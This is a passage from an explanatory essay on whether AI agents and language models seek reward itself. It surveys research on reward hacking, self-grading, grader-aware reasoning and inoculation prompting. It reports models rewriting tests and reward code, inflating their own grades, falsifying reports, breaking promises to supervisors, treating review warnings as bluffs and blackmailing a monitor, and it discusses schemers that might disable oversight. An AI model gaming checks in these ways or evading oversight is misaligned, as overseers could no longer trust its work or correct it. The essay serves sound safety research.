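The third assumption may fail for an agent that learned to value things in the world before it had any concept of its reward signal. Byrnes thinks this is roughly what happens in people. An agent built to Hibbard's design would value things in the world from the start, if its designers could specify the right goal.

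Agents that don't care about reward might still take control of it. Turner's essay quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want control of its reward button, if only to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. The rock-delivering agent avoids the user for the same reason. An agent that valued diamonds might seize the button and never press it, so taking over the reward signal doesn't show that an agent is a wirehead.

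Cohen and colleagues discuss several designs that might avoid the problem, and their concerns with each. One is a myopic agent, which cares only about the near future. In the example above, an agent that looked only 50 steps ahead would expect to gain 0.01 × 0.6 × 50 = 0.3 points from the test, less than the 1 point it might lose. But it would also be poor at long projects, which are much of what people would want an advanced agent to do. Other designs include imitating people instead of maximising reward, and avoiding risk, which might make an agent reluctant to try anything as unusual as covering the camera.

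### A formal counterpart to valuing reality

An agent has Hibbard's property if it scores its plans by what its model implies about the world, not by what it will observe. This is the closest counterpart to the value humans place on reality. The father who won't leave his son for a simulated one judges his options this way, since he knows the real boy would be alone however convincing the copy was. Everitt and Hutter draw the same parallel, and say that a reward-maximising agent would enter the experience machine, while one whose utility depends on the state of the world would not.

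Judging the future by one's present values better explains why people refuse drugs, and it doesn't require any interest in reality. Someone who cared only about having pleasant experiences of painting might refuse a drug that would make him prefer pleasant experiences of chess.

Humans also seem to care about reality only to a degree, because many survey respondents accept a simulated life if it is pleasant enough. Hibbard's agent gives its own sensations no weight. An agent that gave them a small weight might tamper if the reward were large enough, as the mother would at 100 points a day. Ring and Orseau cap reward at 1 per step, and a cap of that kind would keep lightly weighted sensations from outweighing the agent's other concerns.

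None of this work shows that training would produce an agent with Hibbard's property. His agent has it because a programmer wrote the utility function, and Everitt and Hutter's agent obeys its constraint for the same reason. Nobody writes out the goals of a trained neural network, and one rewarded for delivering diamonds might come to value the diamonds or the reading on the diamond counter. These proofs can't provide evidence about which goal develops, though experiments on trained models can.

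The agent's model of the world may also be wrong. Hibbard accepts this, but thinks an agent with a poor model would have simpler problems than wireheading. He says that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. That is true of gross errors, but an agent could predict nearly everything correctly and still misidentify the thing it is supposed to value. Suppose it learns about John Smith's health entirely from his hospital record, and its model treats the record and his health as the same thing. It would edit the record and consider him cured, without any wish to deceive itself.

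## Do language models trained by reward pursue the score or the task?

Developers train language models to write code by setting them problems, running automatic tests on the answers and rewarding the answers that pass. Sometimes a model passes by altering the tests instead of solving the problem. The reward then strengthens whatever led the model to alter the tests, but developers can't tell what that was from the altered tests.

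A model could edit test files out of habit, having learned to do so when it sees them, much as a student might write five paragraphs in every essay because a teacher once liked it. It could be deliberately trying to satisfy the grader, the program or second model that scores the work, like a student who finds out who will mark the essay and writes what that teacher likes. Or it could be pursuing the reward itself, which is the only one of the three that resembles wireheading, like a student who would change the mark in the school's records and skip the essay.

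Suppose a model has learned to edit test files. To tell these motives apart, we would have to change the circumstances and see what it does.

| Change | Habit | Satisfying the grader | Wanting reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader now rejects edited tests, and the model knows this | Keeps editing | Stops | Stops |
| The grader accepts edited tests, but its marks no longer affect reward | Keeps editing | Keeps editing | Loses interest |
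| The model can set its own reward without submitting any work | Ignores the offer | Ignores the offer | Accepts |

A model that pursued the task wouldn't edit the tests in any of these cases. Real models may have mixed motives, or motives that vary by setting.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward-seeking" for any behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. The term covers both satisfying the grader and wanting reward. The paper's experiments can distinguish either one from a habit, but cannot tell the two apart.

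### How often models cheat

In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, beginning with one that rewarded flattery. After learning to game the easier tasks, it occasionally rewrote the code that computed its reward, which nobody had trained it to do. Newer models cheat on ordinary tasks, even without a curriculum designed to elicit cheating.

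METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large collection of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies about 30% of runs. On one of those tasks, o3 cheated every time. METR suggests that cheating was more common on RE-Bench because the model could read the whole scoring program, though the tasks were also harder.

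o3 often knew that it was cheating. When METR asked whether one of its plans fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. The program that drove its boat in circles in CoastRunners had no idea what a race was for, so ignorance can explain its behaviour but not o3's. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably judged its cheating to be acceptable. And knowing that something is wrong is compatible with doing it out of habit, as any smoker can confirm.

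METR's human testers almost never cheated in this way (METR knows of only one case), although they earned more for better scores. They had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

Models also differ in how much they cheat. In a small comparison of five models in *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, o3 cheated by far the most, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), leading models played simple grid games that had a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Without any training on the games, they earned plenty of visible reward but did poorly on the hidden objective, and some of their apparently safe behaviour came from misunderstanding the game. This is weak evidence about motive, because the models couldn't deliberately pursue an objective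 they didn't know about.

A model that has cheated successfully once seems much more likely to cheat again. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports an experiment in which models played a series of games and kept a record of earlier games. Three models played 20 series each. They often needed several games to discover the cheat, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Two other models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, never cheated in this experiment.

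The models repeated the cheat because they could see in their records that it had worked, like Gwern Branwen's network that followed the reward from one lever to another. The study calls cheating "addictive", and the pattern resembles that of the agent that ignored the electrode until someone switched it on, but the cause was different, since these models weren't retrained between games. A model that wanted only to win the game, and saw nothing wrong with the method, would also have repeated the cheat.

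By 2026, cheating had become common enough to interfere with measuring what models can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR (2026) tried to estimate this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
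|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The 95% interval around the middle estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, because excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The figures show how often the model took the score without doing the task as METR intended, but not why. METR also warns that the wording of instructions can affect how much a model cheats. But it observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment, which a simple habit wouldn't require.

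### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting's experiments come closer to wireheading, because the models could set their own reward. Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: summarising news articles, classifying film reviews and doing single-digit sums. In two versions of the training, which used the same prompt, the model answered and then graded its own answer. The versions differed only in whether that grade or an outside measure determined the reward.

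Separating the grade from the reward reduced the models' overrating of their summaries but did not eliminate it. On the other two tasks, the separation led the models to rate their work about accurately or slightly too low. When the grade did set the reward, they overrated their film-review answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, far less than their summaries. Africa and Ting suggest that models start inflating grades sooner when it is unclear what a good answer would be.

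A model that gave itself high grades didn't always abandon the task. Mistral still got about 75% of its sums right while overrating itself, so it seems to have learned both arithmetic and grade inflation.

A habit is enough to explain all of this. Whenever a model happened to give itself a high grade, it received more reward, and the training made high grades more likely next time. The model didn't need to know that its grade set the reward, just as a rat needn't know where the wire goes. Someone could test whether it did know by telling the trained model that an outside grader had taken over. The model should stop inflating its grades if it had been doing so to get reward, but continue if it had only a habit.

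### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues ran a test of this kind on larger models. They trained each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described what a grader rewards. They did this instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or realise it was being tested. The documents never showed an AI system acting on this information, so the model couldn't copy that behaviour from them.

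Their earliest version didn't work. If a model learns only that the grader likes a certain style of code, it may conclude that users like it too and adopt it for their sake. The documents therefore had to set the grader against somebody else. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers style X and the company's leaders prefer style Y, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is:

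gap = rate of X when the grader prefers X − rate of X when the leaders prefer X

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader rather than the leaders, and a negative gap means the reverse. A model with a fixed habit would write the same code in both cases, so its gap would be zero.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each version was trying to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues think this version had learned its role poorly, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

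They then examined o3 at four stages of the training that improved its abilities, before it had any safety training. The style choices were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence on these choices grew as training went on, while the outcomes of conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some sets and uncertain on others.

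Another experiment tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
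| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late model broke its promise about as often as in the 87% condition, so the 9% figure is more informative. A fixed habit of breaking promises would have persisted in the 9% condition, and a model obeying the leaders would have broken the promise. The late model also showed a much larger gap than the early one on a task that tempted it to falsify a report to regulators.

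Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests. When the models chose between two ways of writing a list in Python, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that edited tests. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The documents did not mention editing tests, so learning only to edit tests would not explain the change in how the models wrote lists.

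o3's reasoning, which it writes out before answering, changed in a similar direction. In March 2026 Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya reported on OpenAI's alignment research blog that over the same training, o3 increasingly thought about how somebody might score or monitor its work. On tests of its honesty and obedience, the share of answers in which it remarked that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had never trained on such tests. Longer reasoning doesn't account for the change, because on one task the reasoning stayed about the same length. In another test, the researchers told o3 that scoring above a certain level would prevent its release. Its remarks about being tested became more common over training in that version, but not when a score below the same level would prevent release.

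*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test in which the model has to give one kind of number while a hint suggests that the grader rewards another. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version or the one OpenAI released. It followed the hint even when the researchers wrote it in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable, which the model had to work through step by step. When they warned that people would review its reasoning if it followed the hint, it sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff. A simple habit can't easily explain so much effort to find out what the grader rewards.

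Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of graders. When researchers weakened this representation during training, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This suggests that the model used information about graders to earn reward, though it could do that without valuing reward.

### The case for habits

The sceptical view is that models exploit flawed tests without caring about reward. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a 2026 essay, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit" and argues that most of the bad behaviour people see in everyday use is reflexes. It gives the example of Claude Opus, which often produces work that looks finished but isn't. The model readily agrees that the user dislikes this, but it is almost impossible to make it stop. If it were trying to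 please the user, or even to fool a careless judge, learning that the user isn't fooled should change what it does.

Some of METR's results look like reflexes too. In many runs of one task, o3 wrongly assumed that it had access to the answers to a programming contest and wrote code to read them. There were no answers. METR counted this as cheating because training might have instilled it, while admitting that it isn't clear what there was to cheat with. METR also points out that its tests give the model no reward for a high score. The cheating must have carried over from training, as a monkey that has learned to press a lever for juice might press it in a cage with no juice. (A model that wanted reward could behave in the same way if it mistakenly believed it was still in training.)

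A model might also cheat because it thinks cheating is allowed. METR suggests that o3 may see some tasks as games where finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. A comment on *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* describes o3 convincing itself that its developers really wanted the forbidden action. That might be an excuse for getting a high score, or an honest but very poor guess about a strange situation. Either way, the model's stated reasons are an unreliable guide to its motives.

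The figures for Kimi K2.5 support the sceptics more than those for gpt-oss-120b. Both models had learned to edit tests, but Kimi's coding style moved only 15 points towards the grader, so it may have learned mostly the trick of editing tests. But the invented documents were about OpenAI's grader, which may mean little to a model made by another company. Redwood also had the impression that Kimi had absorbed the training less thoroughly.

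Schoen and Nitishinskaya's study also gives reasons for caution. Successful cheating stayed very rare across o3's training tasks over the period they examined, even as the model thought more about graders. They found no sign that it had become generally malicious. Thinking about graders accompanied good behaviour as well as bad, and they couldn't tell from the model's written reasoning why it behaved badly.

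The late version of o3 is also a poor guide to how the models people use behave. It had no safety training, and few developers would release such a model. On one test of falsifying records, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% in the late version to 0.7% in the released one, and reasoning about graders fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. In samples of real use, OpenAI confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01% of conversations with its coding tool Codex and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. A researcher who worked on the study suspects that these figures are too low for models of o3's generation. The released model may also have learned not to write down its thoughts about graders, and the study can't yet distinguish this from a real change.

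Another argument is that the same kind of training produces most of the helpful behaviour. A commenter on the sceptical essay suggests that when graders use complicated criteria and the tasks resemble real work, a model can't easily guess what will score well, so the simplest way to get a high mark may be to do what the user wants. If so, training encourages cheating when the tests are crude and something close to caring about the task when the graders are good. It would still be hard to tell whether a well-behaved model cared about the task or had concluded that good work was the best way to satisfy its grader.

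One of the researchers behind the experiments with invented documents replied that evidence against the sceptical view keeps growing and that many people see models cheat in everyday coding. The essayist answered that he or she already accepted that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants. In the narrower dispute that remained, the essayist maintains that this adaptation depends on the setting and that most of the trouble in ordinary use has a different cause.

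That seems right on present evidence. Habit alone can't explain why the late version of o3 kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. But nobody has shown that the same motive produces the everyday failures of released models. Those failures persist after they stop being rewarded, as we would expect from a habit.

### Which motives does training select?

In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a general way to predict a model's motives. Training keeps the patterns of thought whose actions lead to their being kept. So instead of asking what the developers intended, they ask which patterns would do best at getting themselves selected. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later essay by one of them, describes three kinds:

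- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something close to it such as reward.
- Schemers want power in the long run, and seek high reward because it helps them survive training.
- Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happened to bring reward, such as making particular tests pass or flattering the user.

A kludge, a fitness-seeker and a schemer could all behave the same way in training, including cheating whenever cheating is rewarded, but they would behave differently afterwards. A kludge is unlikely to carry out a competent plan of a kind that never occurred in training. A fitness-seeker might take any new route to a high score, and a schemer might try to disable the people and systems that supervise it.

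Training favours none of the three if they all earn the same reward, but in practice they may not. Suppose a model trains with ten graders, each with a different weakness. A trick that exploits one weakness works with only one grader, while a model that works out what each grader checks might succeed with eight. Training would then favour working out what graders check, unless the model learned a separate trick for each. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues expect longer and more varied training to increase reward-seeking. Their evidence that it increases over training comes from a single training run of one model family.

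The later essay also says that the theory doesn't account for a model reflecting on its aims and changing them, which might turn out to be the main influence on what AI systems want. The essay adds that the theory explains little about how a motive first arises. Training can select only among motives that the model already has in some form, which is Alex Turner's point about the untried electrode applied to ways of thinking instead of actions.

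None of these experiments can distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from a schemer that wants it for some further purpose. A researcher who worked on o3 rejects the common view that the late version simply wanted reward on the task in front of it, and writes "we can't tell what it is". A commenter objected that a schemer wouldn't follow such an obvious hint about a number, since it would give itself away. The researcher answered that a model with no safety training has had little reason to learn that giving itself away has bad consequences, so it might follow the hint whatever its deeper aims.

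Researchers could extend the method of invented documents with some stating that the grader still marks the work but that its marks no longer affect training, as in the table of predictions. A model that pursued only reward should then stop trying to earn high marks, while one that aimed to satisfy the grader should continue. This is difficult because the model has to believe the documents and not suspect a test. When Højmark and colleagues put conflicting preferences in a prompt instead, one model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

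## Do the cultural and practical barriers exist for a machine?

Before a language model receives any reward, it goes through pretraining, the first stage of its training, in which it learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing. This includes warnings about heroin and research papers about programs that cheat. People learn much of their caution from material like this. But a lot of the writing about AI describes machines that lie, cheat or seize power, and a model may learn from it that machines behave this way, rather than learning what to avoid, as a child does when reading about addicts.

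### Learning from stories about AI

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers used one Claude model to write two sets of documents about Claude. The first set (92 million tokens, or word fragments) described a Claude that always did what users intended and never hacked its reward. The second (150 million tokens) described a Claude that hacked its reward whenever it could. Both sets discussed reward hacking but contained no demonstrations of it.

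The researchers continued pretraining several models on one set of documents or the other, then gave them tasks that invited cheating. One task was to write a persuasive review of a phone, where a model could cheat by playing down the phone's reported faults. The largest model hacked in 4.7% of its answers without the extra documents, 3.5% after training on the documents against hacking, and 9.1% after training on the other set. Haiku, a smaller model, changed in the same directions. Two of the other models responded to only one of the sets, and the researchers call the work preliminary.

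The documents against hacking also had an unwanted effect. The share of answers in which the largest model reasoned about getting reward rose from 0.5% to 2.2%, apparently because some of the documents argued that doing what the user wants is the best way to maximise reward. It was as though a school had told its pupils to stay off drugs because sobriety feels even better. (After the documents in favour of hacking, the share was 7.3%.)

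In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in their training data. They then gave each model thousands of imagined situations with two possible actions, one of which its developers would not want, such as deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the unwanted action.

| Text about AI | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
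|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than leaving the subject out. Many of the added documents described an AI that considered the bad action and explained why it rejected it, so they were more like the story of someone who refused heroin than a lecture about heroin. But the models only chose between two written answers, which may predict their behavior no better than survey answers about the experience machine predict what people would do.

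Further training on example conversations and on preferred answers did not remove the difference. When both models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary text chose the unwanted action 34% of the time, and the one trained with good examples chose it 9% of the time. Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

The documents a model trains on early can also affect what it learns later. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical later training can adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended values they trained on beforehand. Similarly, when Hu and colleagues rewarded honest and hacked answers alike, all their models hacked more, but those previously trained on documents in favour of hacking reasoned about reward much more often. This resembles how people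 with different upbringings may draw different lessons from the same experience.

### When reward contradicts the text

Reading seems to have much less influence once a model has gone through extensive reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained versions of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, without safety training. The versions still differed somewhat on the written questions, but they did not differ consistently in conversations or in tasks where the model had to act, including programming problems it could pass only by cheating. On some tests the version that had read about bad AIs behaved better, perhaps because reading about misconduct made the model more alert to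 it.

A few examples of rule-breaking can be enough to override a model's training on a large amount of text about the rules. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a trading company whose dispatchers follow a charter of seven rules. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples of choosing a ship for a voyage. In every example, the cheapest ship was also the one the charter required. When the charter later required a more expensive ship, the model followed it 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. This second model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although in conversation it endorsed the charter as much as the first model did.

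Those examples used imitation learning. With another model, the researchers compared imitation with reinforcement learning on tasks where following the charter and saving money earned the same reward. Having read about the charter changed how often the model followed it by 34 percentage points after imitation, and by 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model did write out its reasoning, it often considered the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still chose the cheaper ship.

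Values that developers teach directly don't reliably prevent cheating either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes training the model gpt-oss-20b to have a particular character, starting with documents that set out its principles, and then rewarding it on programming tasks where it could cheat. The model cheated despite the character training.

The way developers train models helps to explain why. Hu and colleagues also gave their models programming problems with a flaw that let a model overwrite the test. After minimal further training, the Haiku model tried this in 0.02% of cases without extra documents and in 0.01% after the documents against hacking. Even if that difference is real, halving the rate does less good here than it would among people. If a warning halved the number of people who tried heroin, each person who stayed away would be safe. But developers run many copies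 of a model during training and use the results to update a single set of weights, the numbers that determine how every copy behaves. At a rate of 0.01%, we would expect the copies to try overwriting the test about 10 times in 100,000 cases, and the chance that none would try is about 1 in 22,000. If one of them succeeds, the reward makes all the copies more likely to try it.

This is nearly the opposite of how people learn from addicts. A man who sees crack ruin his brother learns to avoid the drug, whereas a copy of a model effectively receives the reward that another copy got.

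### Permission to cheat

Human disapproval of cheating may still affect a model after it has learned to cheat. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported using reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks with exploitable flaws, with rewards only for passing the tests. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to cheat also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety research. They sometimes pretended to share their developers' aims.

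A likely explanation is that human writing associates cheating with bad character, so training a model to cheat also strengthens other behaviour associated with cheats. Similarly, a boy who has always heard that only delinquents smoke may decide after his first cigarette that he is a delinquent and start shoplifting.

If so, telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case should help. This method, called inoculation prompting, was the most reliable remedy tested in Anthropic's study. Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so a model could pass them only by cheating. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so nearly every time. They then averaged ten measures of misconduct, including whether the model used blackmail to stop a monitoring system or framed a colleague for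 breaking the law.

| What the model learned about cheating | Average misconduct after learning to cheat |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Permission in the instructions during training | About the same as models that never learned to cheat |
| 56,000 earlier documents presenting cheating as useful | 0.37 to 0.55 |

The documents were meant to give the same permission in advance, by explaining that cheating helps developers find flaws. The model trained on them spoke well of cheating and defended it in debates, but it turned out worse than a model that had read nothing about the subject. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the existing association between cheating and misconduct. Other documents, which described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, did shift the model's moral reasoning in the intended direction once it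 learned to hack. So it may be easier to teach a new association than to remove one built up over hundreds of billions of words of pretraining. These results come from one model and one set of tasks. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute also found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested.

Inoculation can also reduce cheating itself. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen 2, to imitate programming solutions that all cheated by passing only the test shown. When the training instructions asked for this kind of solution, the model later cheated less and solved more problems correctly than a model trained without those instructions. With two of the four wordings tested, it did better than before this training.

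Suppose a model cheats 5% of the time normally and 80% of the time when asked to. Training it to cheat every time has to raise the rate by 95 points without the request but only 20 points with it, so training with the request should change the model's general habits less. Steven Byrnes's "finders keepers" works the same way, since a reward produces little learning when something else already predicts it. In line with this, Wichers and colleagues found that in four of five cases, the requests that produced more of the bad behaviour before training also gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth case, Qwen 2, none of the requests made the model cheat before training, yet some still protected it, so this explanation must be incomplete.

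A model trained this way still learns how to cheat. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated nearly every time when their instructions included a hint about the loophole, and almost never without it. Tan and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained models to write insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models then behaved well by default, but telling them "You are evil" brought back the bad behaviour, and even an instruction to write secure code brought back some of it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports similar relapses in GPT-4.1 under harmless instructions.

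The soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam may be a fair comparison. Most stopped when they came home, but they were unlikely ever to return to the barracks where they had used it. A model's users choose what to type, so they may enter the words that trigger its old behaviour at any time.

### Reaching the reward without surgery

Most of the practical obstacles to wireheading in people come from the brain's anatomy and chemistry, and a program in training has neither.

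| | Human brain | Language model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signals | Several routes that merge late | Usually one number for each attempt |
| Upper limit | Neurons can fire only so fast | Whatever the designers set |
| Tolerance | Drugs lose their effect and leave a low | Constant reward stops teaching, but causes no low |
| Access | Surgery, or a drug that spreads through the brain | Permission to change a file or program |
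| Editing oneself | Slow and indirect | Possible if the system can reach its own weights |

Reward can lose its effect in a machine too, although for a different reason. A common training method compares the reward for each attempt with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem:

advantage = reward − group average

Suppose one of four attempts cheats and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the cheating attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and training strengthens cheating. (In practice, developers often also divide the advantage by how much the rewards vary.) Once all four attempts cheat, each has an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0 and the model stops changing. Jose and Stastny saw this in their experiment. Nothing corresponds to withdrawal, so nothing pushes the model to stop cheating.

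The remaining obstacle is computer security. Developers can run the scoring program on a separate machine that the model can't alter, which may protect the reward as well as the skull protects the brain's reward circuits. This protection depends on developers getting the details right, and a more capable model will be better at finding their mistakes, whereas a more intelligent person would still need a surgeon to reach those circuits.

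An agent that can edit itself won't necessarily wirehead. In *AGI and Wireheading*, an online discussion, Byrnes imagines a machine that would let him change the connections in his own brain. He says he wouldn't turn his pleasure up to infinity, because he isn't a hedonist. If he weren't too scared to use the machine, he would probably try to become a kinder person. He also points out that reading a philosophy book is already an irreversible experiment on his brain. An AI that could edit itself would presumably also choose its edits by what it valued at the time, and be just as unsure how they would turn out.

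Intense reward might also impair a machine's thinking less than a person's. Byrnes suspects that people can't think straight during an intense high because the dopamine system takes part in ordinary thought. An AI built the same way would be too confused to stop anyone from switching it off. But designers could, perhaps by accident, build one that thinks normally however high its reward is.

### When there is no reward to stimulate

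Most language models receive no reward while people are using them. Developers compute rewards during training, use them to adjust the weights, and then release the model with its weights fixed. Hibbard noted in 2013 that an agent without a reward signal can't have an exact counterpart to the rat's electrode. In this sense, wireheading is harder for a deployed model than for any human.

The example of the agent and the electrode shows what this means. If a is the fraction of each error that the agent adds to its estimate, the rule is:

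new value = old value + a × error

An agent that has finished learning has a learning rate, a, of 0. If pressing a button then starts to give it a reward of 10 through an electrode, its estimate of the button's value stays at 0 + 0 × 10 = 0. It could press the button a thousand times without coming to prefer it. People differ because their brains keep learning from reward throughout their lives.

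A deployed model can still behave in ways that were rewarded during training, including cheating on tests. It may also write notes about what worked and consult them later. But if it valued reward itself, it would have to restart its training, or get someone else to, before it could receive any more.

This barrier would largely disappear with continual learning, in which a system keeps adjusting its weights while in use. If it learned from reward, it might be able to influence the source of that reward, such as customers' ratings or its own assessment of its work. Developers would also lose the chance to finish testing a model before it changed, possibly within a week.

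The first use would be much more dangerous if copies of an agent shared what they learned. With an a of one twentieth, the agent in the example preferred ordinary life until its third press. If a thousand copies pooled their experience, three of them could press the button once each, and all thousand would then prefer the button to ordinary life.

### Before or after values form

Byrnes thinks the timing of an agent's access to its reward channel matters a great deal. He expects people who build AI that learns like a brain to discover quickly that they can't give a "baby" version easy access, because it would try the channel at once and then do nothing else. He is much less sure that an "adult" that already understands itself and has goals would do the same if someone gave it access and explained what the channel did. His answer is "maybe, maybe not".

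Byrnes gives the same reason here as for his own indifference to cocaine, which is that the brain credits only thoughts that reward has followed. The thought "I am going to feel really good" has often come before reward, so wireheading has some appeal even to someone who has never tried it, but concern for a family can outweigh that appeal. Byrnes adds that a person intensely addicted to wireheading might be as horrified by the thought of giving it up for a family as a parent would be by the thought of giving up their family to wirehead. Two people with the same brain and the same options could therefore end up with opposite values because they met those options in a different order.

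Language models don't fit neatly into either of Byrnes's categories. Unlike a baby, a pretrained model can explain what a reward signal is and how programs have cheated to get one. But it has not yet received any reward, so it hasn't acquired values the way his adult has. The text it was trained on may have given it something similar, as the effect of good examples suggests, but reinforcement learning can quickly override this.

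The adult can also decline the first session, but a model in training may not be able to. Its developers make its choices partly random so that it tries different things, and over enough attempts a small chance of trying something becomes a near certainty. Settled values would protect an agent better if it had stopped exploring at random by the time it got access.

Metoyer's grid world, where agents had to fetch a key and unlock a door, would be a simple place to test the effect of timing. His agents could reset their needs from the start of training, and hardly any of them learned the task. A researcher could instead add the reset action only after agents reliably reached the goal. If Byrnes is right about the order, most of them should keep going to the door, provided they rarely act at random. If they act at random more often, more of them should discover the reset and stop going.

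## If an AI declined to wirehead, would its designers get what they want?

Suppose the kitchen robot, whose owner rewards it for using cleaning fluid, has come to value using up the fluid for its own sake. It won't rewrite the reading on the fluid meter, because that would use no fluid. It declines to wirehead for much the same reason a father declines a simulated son. But it will pour every bottle in the house down the sink, leaving the owner with a dirty kitchen.

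So an AI can refuse to wirehead without sharing its designers' aims. What they get depends on what it pursues instead.

| What the AI pursues | Would it wirehead? | What its designers would get |
|---|---|---|
| The intended aim, such as a clean kitchen | No, since a false reading cleans nothing | What they want, if they chose the aim well |
| A correlate of that aim, such as using up fluid | No, since a false reading uses no fluid | What they want, until the correlate and the aim come apart |
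| The reward signal | Yes, once it can get away with it | Good work while they control the reward, then perhaps a struggle over it |
| Its own survival through training | Only if tampering helped it survive | Good results in training, then whatever it wanted to survive for |

Suppose a manufacturer trains a hundred robots and sells copies of the one with the highest score. A robot of the last kind wants to be chosen, so it would alter its meter if nobody would notice, but it would lose interest in the reading once the manufacturer had chosen it. *Scheming AIs* (2023) treats AIs that play along with training to gain power later as the most frightening kind. It also notes that a real system could mix several of these motives, and that an AI that pursues exactly the goal it was given can still go wrong if its designers specified that goal badly.

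Designers can't tell from good behaviour in training which kind of AI they have. If someone blocked the sink and sealed the meter, robots of all four kinds would scrub the floor, and the manufacturer would have no reason to prefer one to another based on their scores.

The robot that loves cleaning fluid learned exactly what its owner rewarded, so the fault was in the reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this misspecification and cites an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. It distinguishes this from misgeneralisation, in which an AI draws the wrong lesson from its training, as can happen even when the reward is right.

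### The agent that ran past the coin

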